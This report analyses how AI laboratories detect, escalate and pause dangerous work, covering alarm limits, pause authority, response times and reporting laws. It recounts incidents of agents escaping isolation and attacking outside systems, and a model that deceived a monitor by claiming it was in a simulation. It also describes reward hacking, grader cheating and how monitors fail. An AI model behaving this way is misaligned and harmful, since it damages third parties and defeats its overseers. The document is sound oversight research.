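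A fair assessment of the June 27 decision should use only what the responders had established that day. They had found that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and using a shared server to move through the network. The responders could tell from this that the isolation had failed, without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping a single evaluation run would have caused little disruption, so even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

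Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, though. The agents had other runs and other routes, and even replacing the whole server in July delayed them only briefly. Telling the leaders who dealt with the July outage what the on-call staff knew in June would probably have helped more. The leaders could then have kept the evaluations off until they understood how the agents were cooperating.

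OpenAI says its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The estimate also covers only detection, and the June alert had already reached people two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has since addressed how staff respond to alerts by adopting a rule on when those who are paged must pause the work.

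### Anthropic's dismissed flags

Anthropic had a similar problem with warnings about its training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in *environments*, each consisting of a task, its tools and a grading program. A faulty environment can teach the model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one the monitors flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

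In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and gradeable cheats, and it reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic does not say how many correct flags they dismissed, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

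An Anthropic experiment suggests that the harm from wrongly dismissed flags can spread well beyond the faulty task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. A few wrongly dismissed flags would do less damage than 80 faulty environments at once.

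Anthropic had acted promptly on a stranger sign in February. Staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Because that checkpoint was recent, stopping set training back relatively little.

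A search of a large laboratory's records can produce millions of flags. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for past break-ins and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. An error in selecting transcripts had left out a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

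That is about one in every 1.3 million flagged runs. Spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have taken about 77 working years. A search this broad is useful for finding old incidents, but it flags too many runs for an on-call engineer to review.

AI reviewers can wrongly accept the reasoning of the agent they are reviewing. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, they missed the most worrying of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model kept asserting that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI agents helping with their analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. People can make the same mistake. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it relied on what Claude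 said it believed, but later judged that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning. At least one reviewer should therefore judge an agent's actions without seeing its explanation.

### Alarm limits in industry

Refineries and power stations have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. In July 1994 an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. The refinery had classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the label did little to help the operators decide which to handle first.

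An association of industrial equipment users published a guide to alarm systems in 1999, known as EEMUA 191. It gives benchmarks for the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal running:

| Average alarm rate | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
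| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most a person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood.

The standard also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Before engineers add one, they have to record its likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. If they can't name a response, the signal belongs in a log. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours require escalation suggests that its responders had no set response for agents that message one another. On June 27 they had to work out how to respond as well as investigate the alert.

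The industrial rates are too high for laboratories. A refinery operator can often respond to an alarm within minutes by adjusting a valve, but if checking a surprising score takes half an hour, 150 alerts would take 75 hours. Software companies are a closer comparison. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends no more than two incidents per 12-hour on-call shift, because each takes about six hours to resolve and follow up. That allows 28 incidents a week with round-the-clock cover. The earlier example of 10,000 experiments a week produces about 12 flags, which is within that limit, but 100,000 experiments would produce about 102, which is far above it.

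People also respond to fewer alarms when many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants in an experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real jumps in capability are rare too, so a reviewer may wrongly dismiss one even with plenty of time to examine it.

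Anthropic reports that the number of flags outgrew its capacity to deal with them, which fits this picture of overload. OpenAI has published no evidence that its on-call staff were overloaded on June 27. The staff investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, so unclear instructions or familiarity with odd behaviour may explain their decision better than overload does.

### Making a dismissal harder to get wrong

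OpenAI is developing severity levels that would define which behaviours staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June 27 alert would have met both descriptions, so staff would have had to pass it on whatever they thought of it. But OpenAI wrote those examples after the incident, and a list written in April might not have included agents messaging one another. A laboratory could cover such gaps by escalating anything that the responders have never seen before. It also has to limit how many alerts get the highest severity level. Guidance on industrial alarms suggests giving the highest priority to about 5% of alarms, compared with 87% at Milford Haven.

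Reviewers should also have to write down why they dismiss a flag and what would change their minds. An entry for June 27 might have read:

> Agents in an ExploitGym run are scanning the network and using the package server as a message board. The run can continue because they cannot reach the internet. This should be reopened if any of them does.

OpenAI has not said that this was the reason. If it had been, the team that saw agents on the internet in May could have corrected it immediately, and the leaders who handled the July outage would have found the message board on file. Dismissing 12 flags a week at five minutes each would take an hour. The danger is that reviewers start pasting in "expected behaviour in a hacking test", which nobody can check.

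A second person therefore needs to read some of the dismissals. That person could review every dismissal at the highest severity within a day and a random sample of the rest each week. If 5% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. A weekly review is too slow for an overnight emergency, but it would have reached the June 27 decision by July 4, a week before the intrusion. The second reader should not own the work, just as a research team should not be the only judge of its own scores. Owners can still help in other ways, and Anthropic expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its flags more accurate.

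A laboratory can measure how often people dismiss real problems by planting test alerts. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, then telling screeners whether they spotted them. A laboratory could replay a past case with the names and dates changed, and cancel the test before anyone stops real work. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real problem in five, 20 planted cases have about a 99% chance of exposing at least one such mistake. The tests would also make alerts that appear to deserve investigation less rare. In a week with 12 flags, about two of them real, adding four planted cases would raise the number of such alerts from about two in 12 to about six in 16. But the tests would take up staff time, and people who come to expect them may mistake a real emergency for a test.

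### The objection to more alerts

Engineers who have worked with noisy alarms may object that any new monitor will make matters worse. The earlier example shows when they are right. Its looser rule flagged 90% of real jumps, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. If staff behave like the participants in the alarm experiment and investigate only 15% of the flags, more or less at random, they will find about 14% of the real jumps. The stricter rule flagged 74% of real jumps, and 60% of its flags were correct. If staff investigate 60% of those flags, they will find about 44% of the jumps, roughly three times as many.

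The looser rule does better only if people investigate nearly everything it flags. This is more realistic when the flags can wait for working hours and a program has already run quick checks and merged duplicates. A laboratory could page people only for flags that meet the strict rule and queue the rest for the next working day. With 10,000 experiments a week, that would produce two or three pages and about nine queued flags each week. About once every three weeks, one of the queued flags would be a real jump.

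## Who can pause the work

An engineer paged at 2:20 a.m. about an unexpected capability result has to know whether on-call staff may stop the six follow-up runs or whether someone senior must agree first. A pause involves three decisions: whether to stop the work for an hour, whether to keep it stopped for days, and whether to restart it. Mistakes in these decisions have very different consequences, so the same person shouldn't have the authority to make all three.

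### Stopping, holding and restarting

Suppose each of the six runs uses 500 processors at $3 an hour. Stopping them all costs $9,000 an hour, and the team can usually resume each run from its last checkpoint. A one-hour stop is worthwhile if it has a 1% chance of preventing more than $900,000 of damage. The engineer is already awake and looking at the evidence, while an executive may take an hour to reach. These are good reasons to let on-call staff stop work without asking for approval.

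Keeping the runs stopped for a week would cost about $1.5 million and might delay a release that other teams depend on. An on-call engineer can't weigh that against the danger, so the risk owner should decide whether to do so. The runs should stay stopped until then, because if they restarted automatically after an hour, anyone who wanted them to continue would only have to wait.

Restarting work should need agreement from people outside the project, even if one engineer could order the stop. A mistaken restart can do irreversible damage, and the people keenest to restart are usually those whose experiments are waiting. Whoever approves a restart also has to know why the work stopped. OpenAI's leaders did not know this in July, when evaluations resumed although on-call staff had already found the agents' message board.

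Dangerous work is much less likely to be stopped if several teams must agree to stop it. Suppose the safety, security and research teams each recognise a real danger 60% of the time, independently of one another. If any one team can stop the work, it stops in 94% of real cases. If all three must agree, it stops in 22%. Letting any one team stop the work also causes more false stops. If each team wrongly stops 5% of harmless work, together they stop 14%. That rate is tolerable if each stop lasts an hour, but not if it lasts weeks. In practice, teams that read the same alert will make some of the same mistakes, so the gap between 94% and 22% will be narrower.

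### Software that stops first

After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic briefly paused its internal tests and built a classifier, a program that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, and the task stays stopped if nobody answers.

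A false alarm in such a test does little harm. If the classifier wrongly ended six of the 300 tasks in the overnight hacking test, the score would fall by at most two percentage points. A laboratory should still count those tasks separately, because recording them as failures would make the model look slightly weaker than it is.

Stopping first is harder during reinforcement learning. If the model lost reward whenever the classifier flagged its behavior, training could teach it to do the same thing less visibly. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. Some high-risk training environments were still turned off at the end of August, pending human review.

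Ending one task may not be enough when agents work together, so someone also needs the power to stop the whole batch. Stopping any one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have left hundreds of others running.

Even when software pauses the work, the wrong person may be able to restart it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a monitor that can pause a model's session and alert its user, who can resume the work after deciding that the alarm was false. This is reasonable for one coding session, where the user knows the task and can see what the model did. It would be a poor rule for a suspicious hacking score, because the person who most wants the work finished would decide whether to restart it.

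### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that relies more on people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive to run than the last. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By late October, four automated layers preceded any human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

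The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, and would presumably add much more if the most capable investigators read everything. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the monitoring uses overall. Monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7 it has also been required whenever Astra uses tools.

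OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It would have required the on-call staff who let the run continue on June 27 to show that the alert was false, but their own findings suggested it was real.

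The rule doesn't specify what happens if the research team considers an alert false and the security team disagrees. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also describes paged responders as having "the option" to end experiments, which is weaker than a duty. A laboratory could settle both points by requiring every paged team to clear the alert and letting any one team stop the work.

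A bigger problem is that people may not answer, for example because they are asleep. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 such alerts a month, five of them real, and staff miss one in ten. About once every two months, a real violation would continue because nobody responded. Without an automatic cut-off, the rule fails whenever this happens. OpenAI said in August that it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations if paged staff did not respond within a short time.

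By November, OpenAI had a faster way to carry out a stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system checks whether a task still has permission each time the task requests more output. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request until service returns. Monitors can also pause a task when the risk is high enough. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that software now stops work without waiting for a human decision if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

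| Order of action | Example | If nobody answers | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops the task, then tells a person | Anthropic's classifier | The task stays stopped | Clear violations that could do harm within minutes |
| People must stop the work unless they can clear the alert | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The work continues, unless there is an automatic cut-off | Serious alerts that need some judgement |
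| People are told, and the work continues until someone decides | OpenAI's response on June 27 | The work continues | Results that cannot do harm before someone reads them |

Most surprising scores probably belong in the last row, because most are errors and many concern small models that nobody is about to use. The choice of row should depend on what the model could do before a person replies. Even 30 minutes may be too slow if the pipeline runs quickly.

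### Surprising scores and Toyota's stop cord

OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's classifier both cover boundary violations, not surprising scores. If the overnight model stayed inside its sandbox, neither would have stopped it.

A capability result can lead to a pause, as when OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra in August. OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. But the pause was a decision about a whole model, and the rule OpenAI published eleven days after it set no deadline for surprising scores.

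A pause rule could follow the method used in Toyota's car factories, which Jeffrey Liker describes in *The Toyota Way* (2004). A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls the team leader, but the line keeps moving. The leader has until the car reaches the end of that workstation, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, to solve the problem and cancel the signal. Otherwise that segment of the line stops. A few spare cars between segments let the next segment continue for several minutes, so one worker's signal rarely stops the whole factory.

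The line stops at a point that managers chose in advance, unless someone deals with the problem before then. The worker therefore doesn't have to prove that the problem justifies a stop, and the leader doesn't have to order one.

In the overnight example, a suitable fixed point is 3:00 a.m., when the first larger model is due to begin its hacking test. The program that flags the 61% would give the signal at 2:00. All six follow-up runs could continue for the next hour, but the larger models could not start their hacking tests until someone cleared the score. If nobody woke up, the laboratory would lose some test time, but the smaller runs would be unaffected. An agent could safely be allowed to give the same signal, as long as no agent could cancel it.

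When a worker on a Toyota assembly line pulls the andon cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line keeps moving to a fixed point, where it stops unless the problem has been solved. This delay is safe only if little can go wrong before the line stops. A badly fitted door does no damage while the leader walks over, but an agent that has reached the internet can do damage before anyone responds. A delayed pause therefore suits unexpected test scores better than unexpected actions by an agent, for which software should stop the task immediately.

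### Formal authority at three companies

Once the larger models are on hold, someone has to decide how long they stay there. The companies' published frameworks assign decisions about dangerous capabilities roughly as follows:

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders | Company leadership | The board |
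| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, drawing on staff assessments | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its authority over the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger protections, and the company's leaders make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "critical" level needs safeguards during development, while one at "high", the next level down, needs them only before deployment. The framework therefore gives little basis for pausing a running experiment over a surprising score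 that falls short of "critical".

This arrangement was changing in summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that it remains. The dispute matters because an advisory group needs staff who can quickly tell it whether a result is dangerous.

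At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The officer and the chief executive make the decisions and share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. This comes closer to naming a risk owner than the other two frameworks do, but the chief executive also runs the business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also notes that in February the company softened its previously firm commitment to pause.

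Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set to go off before a model reaches a dangerous level. The February 2025 version left approval of the response to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples. A September revision extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Those reviews would cover a model that thousands of agents use every day, but probably not a small experimental model running overnight.

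All three frameworks were designed mainly for decisions about a model, often before its release. They do not specify who may stop a particular experiment overnight, how soon the decision-makers must hear of it, or whether the work continues in the meantime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closest. It describes an incident response plan that covers detection, severity, investigation and outside reporting, and both employees and monitors can raise an incident. But the framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has already deployed, and it has no rule for pausing an experiment. It assigns legal responsibility to two companies and oversight in Europe to the board of one of them, but does not name an individual owner for any risk.

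After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who has the right to pause or end affected activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify affected outsiders and approve restoration. Listing restoration separately is sensible because it lets the company give that power to different people. But the promise concerns incidents of misalignment, in which a model departs from what its developers intended. An unexpected score of 61% from a model that followed its instructions isn't such an incident, so the new rights may not cover it. A laboratory could close this gap in a page of text by naming the roles that may stop each kind of run, the person they must then call, and the people who must agree before it restarts.

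### The pressure to keep going

People who have the power to stop work often don't use it. At General Motors' factory in Fremont, California, workers learned that the line must never stop. Former employees told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that they let cars go past with missing or wrong parts, which someone else would fix later. General Motors closed the plant in 1982. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, which rehired many of the same workers and gave them a cord to stop the line. John Shook, who helped to train them, wrote in 2010 that the plant's quality went from the worst at General Motors to the best within a year. Toyota changed much else at the same time, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement. Shook stressed that the cord came with a promise that someone would come to help within the time it took to do the job once.

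AI laboratories have strong reasons to keep work going. OpenAI reported that its security improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Those decisions show that the company's leaders will accept a long delay, at least after a public incident. An engineer who pauses work at 2 a.m. has less protection, particularly if executives have insisted that tests must not delay releases, as two OpenAI employees reportedly said their executives had.

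The engineer's record will also look worse than it is. Under the stricter flagging rule described earlier, 60% of pages concern a real jump. An engineer who correctly follows a rule to stop work after every page will therefore stop harmless work about four times in ten pages on average, with a better than 99% chance of doing so at least once. Everyone can see the lost processor time. If the engineer instead lets ten runs continue, the harm may never happen or may appear months later in someone else's project. A manager who judges engineers by these visible results will teach them not to stop work.

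A laboratory should judge a stop by what the engineer knew at the time. It could put in writing that a stop made in good faith will not count against anyone's pay or promotion. It could also charge the lost processor time to a central budget, so that the affected team doesn't resent the person who stopped the work. Finally, it could count false stops and worry if there are none. If four in ten alerts are false and nobody has ever stopped harmless work, staff are probably waiting until they are nearly certain.

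People might abuse this protection. A nervous engineer could stop everything, or someone could interrupt a rival team's experiments. Letting each person pause work for only an hour limits the disruption, and a log of who stopped what and why makes a pattern of misuse easy to see. The protection would cover pauses made in good faith, including honest mistakes, but not those made out of a grudge.

Employees can't count on the law for this protection. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. An engineer who stops a run over a score that turns out to come from a bug may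 not have made such a report.

### What companies must report to governments

SB 53 also requires companies to report some incidents, as does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice has a reporting requirement too, for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

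| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same incidents | 72 hours |
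| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving a model | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Deception is the only category in California's SB 53 that requires no actual harm, and it is narrow. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, and this must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under this category, and whether it does is debatable. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion much better.

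The deadlines are also less demanding than they look, because the clock starts only when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI would have met any of them, since it linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day. The weeks in which staff saw the warnings but did not recognise what they meant would not have counted towards any deadline.

An alarming result without an incident creates no urgent duty under any of the three. The overnight score of 61% involves no injury, breach or deception. In California, it might eventually appear in the summary of risks from internal model use that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Europe, a company must update a model's safety report if it has reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. OpenAI gives the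 example of further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, but the requirement applies to models already covered by the rules. The AI Act separately gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission when a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, far more than small experimental models would use.

California's law has a similar gap. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, the duty to report incidents may not cover some of the world's most capable models.

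Governments therefore depend on companies to volunteer this kind of news. OpenAI told the US government about Astra in August and in September adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing cases of misalignment. Under its own framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An official who received such a warning would have few ways to act on it. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop an experiment. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or recall a model on the market, but the overnight model would never have reached the market.

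## How much human delay a fast pipeline can tolerate

A right to stop an experiment is useful only if someone can exercise it before harm occurs. A laboratory can measure its response time in rehearsals, but it can only estimate the time to harm, so it needs a generous margin between the two.

### The time budget

Response time is the sum of six delays. These are plausible figures for the overnight example if a program watches the scores and an engineer is on call:

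| Step | What happens | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A program compares the score with the forecast | 1 | 2:01 |
| Checking | The program rescores the answers and compares the settings | 18 | 2:19 |
| Notification | The page reaches the engineer's phone | 1 | 2:20 |
| Acknowledgement | The engineer wakes up and logs in | 10 | 2:30 |
| Decision | The engineer reads the alert and a few logs | 25 | 2:55 |
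| Shutdown | The runs stop | 1 | 2:56 |

The response takes 56 minutes in total. In the example, it finishes about two hours before a larger model breaks into the laboratory's systems at 5:00, but only four minutes before the first larger model's hacking test, due at 3:00. Faster software wouldn't help much, because the engineer accounts for 35 of the 56 minutes.

The engineer may also sleep through the page. Suppose this happens one time in ten, and an unanswered page goes to a colleague after 15 minutes. The colleague would stop the runs at 3:11, too late for the hacking test but well before the break-in. If the colleague misses pages just as often, and independently, both will miss about one in 100. ISA (2016), from the society behind the alarm standard described earlier, questions whether a designer can confidently assume a single operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. A laboratory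 that needs this level of reliability should have at least two people on call and plan for a response of 71 minutes, not 56.

Without the program, detection takes until 8:30, when a researcher opens the summary. The example had six follow-up runs by 2:20 and 40 by 3:30, a rate of about 29 an hour between those times. If agents keep launching them at that rate, the night goes like this:

| Time | Follow-up runs started | Event |
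|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 0 | The score of 61% appears |
| 2:20 | 6 | |
| 3:00 | 25 | The first larger model begins its hacking test |
| 3:30 | 40 | |
| 4:00 | 55 | |
| 5:00 | 84 | A larger model breaks into the laboratory's systems |
| 6:00 | 113 | |
| 7:00 | 142 | |
| 8:00 | 171 | |
| 8:30 | 186 | A researcher opens the summary |

Someone then has to work out which of the 186 runs to trust, which takes 31 hours at ten minutes each. In the version with an alert, software stopped new launches from the recipe by 2:20, so there were only six runs to check.

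Assuming a steady rate may be too optimistic, because follow-up runs produce results that prompt more runs. Six runs at 2:20 and 40 at 3:30 also fit a pattern of doubling every 26 minutes, which would reach about 460 runs by 5:00 if the laboratory had enough processors. A limit on how many runs may build on an unreviewed result would prevent this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar limit on how many sub-agents can run at once. The paper is for organisations that deploy agents in their business, but the same control would work in a research pipeline.

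### Whether to pause during the review

While the checks continue, the engineer has to decide whether the six runs should continue too. Let *c* be the hourly cost of pausing them, *p* the probability that the danger is real, and *h* the harm that a real danger does in each hour the work continues. Over a review of *T* hours, pausing costs *c* × *T*, and continuing costs *p* × *h* × *T* on average. Pausing is therefore better when

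*p* × *h* × *T* > *c* × *T*, or *p* > *c* / *h*.

Whether the engineer should pause the six runs during a review doesn't depend on how long the review takes. Pausing costs $9,000 an hour. If a real danger would do $100,000 of harm an hour, the engineer should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 9%. At 15%, pausing saves an average of $6,000 an hour. A short review is not a reason to let the runs continue, because it reduces the cost of pausing and the expected harm in the same proportion.

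At a probability of 15%, pausing is right if the harm would exceed $60,000 an hour. The engineer only needs to judge whether the harm would be above or below that figure. But the 15% must be the probability of real danger, which may be much lower than the probability that the score is real. A model could be excellent at hacking and still have no way to reach anything outside its sandbox.

The length of the review matters again if stopping has a fixed cost. Suppose stopping the six runs throws away 20 minutes of work since their last checkpoints, worth $3,000. If pausing saves $6,000 an hour, it is worthwhile only if the review takes more than half an hour. The hourly cost of pausing can also rise, for instance when a long pause starts to delay a release. The engineer should redo the calculation as the checks come in, because obvious cheating in the logs may cut the probability from 15% to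 1%.

Some harm happens all at once. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, stopping it afterwards doesn't undo the copy. Suppose the engineer somehow knows that a real danger would cause a $10 million loss at 5:00 and nothing before then. A two-hour review that starts at 2:30 will finish at 4:30, so the runs can safely continue. An eight-hour review will finish at 10:30, so the runs have to pause from 5:00 until then, five and a half hours. The pause costs $49,500, which is worth paying if the chance of real danger is above about 0.5%.

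In practice nobody knows when the point of no return will come. If it is equally likely to come at any moment in the next six hours, and the danger is real, each hour of continued work adds a sixth of the $10 million loss, or about $1.7 million, to the expected harm. Because the expected harm grows steadily, the first rule applies again, and the length of the review doesn't affect the decision for reviews of up to six hours. At a 15% chance of real danger, continuing the runs for another 15 minutes costs $62,500 on average, while pausing them for that time costs $2,250. An engineer who can't tell when the damage would become irreversible should therefore pause immediately.

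### How queues defeat reviewers

The 56-minute response assumes that the engineer has nothing else to do. Osmani, writing from a software engineer's perspective in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, points out that starting another agent takes a keystroke, but someone still has to check its work and reconcile it with the other agents' changes. When several alerts arrive close together, they have to wait for the same person.

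Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one reviewer deals with them in order, clearing an average of *μ* an hour when busy. If the time needed for each review also varies at random (technically, with an exponential distribution), the average time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

For a reviewer who can clear four alerts an hour, this gives:

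| Alerts an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clearance | Chance an alert is still open after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 20 minutes | 0.01% |
| 1.9 | 48% | 29 minutes | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 75% | 1 hour | 5% |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 55% |

Doubling the alerts from 1.9 to 3.8 an hour makes the average time from alert to decision about ten times as long, although the reviewer can still keep up in principle. The reviewer can't use quiet hours to get ahead, and has almost no free time to catch up when five alerts arrive together. Above four alerts an hour, the queue grows without limit.

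The five hours is a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty takes days to reach it. But real alerts probably come in clusters, which make queues longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that a reviewer tired by a long queue works as well and as fast as a fresh one.

At 3.8 alerts an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time from five hours to 19 minutes. Prioritizing alerts also helps when there is only one reviewer. If one alert in ten is urgent and the reviewer drops everything for it, urgent alerts take about 17 minutes on average, while the others take about five and a half hours. This works only if the urgent label is accurate, since a dangerous result labelled as routine will wait with the rest.

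The other way to shorten the queue is to slow the agents. If alerts arrive in proportion to experiments, halving launches cuts alerts from 3.8 an hour back to 1.9. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track how long alerts wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would have to add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

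The limit on alerts per reviewer should be far below what a reviewer can theoretically handle. To clear 95% of alerts within an hour, a person who can review four an hour should receive only about one an hour. That leaves the reviewer free for three-quarters of the shift, and managers looking for savings may see that time as waste. The reviewer can use it for work that is easy to interrupt, but not for a second job with its own deadlines.

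Surprising scores alone are unlikely to overload a reviewer soon. At one false flag per 1,000 experiments, a laboratory would have to run about 640,000 experiments a week to produce 3.8 flags an hour. Alerts about agents' actions add to that load, and they can quickly reach the millions, as Anthropic's search for past break-ins showed. A laboratory could therefore reserve some reviewers for capability results, so that a rare jump in ability isn't missed among routine security alerts.

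### Chemical plants, reactors and stock exchanges

Chemical engineers have a close equivalent of time to harm. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines the term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. It adds that the safety system should be fast enough even in the worst case. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate how much of this time remains after an alarm:

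time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change.

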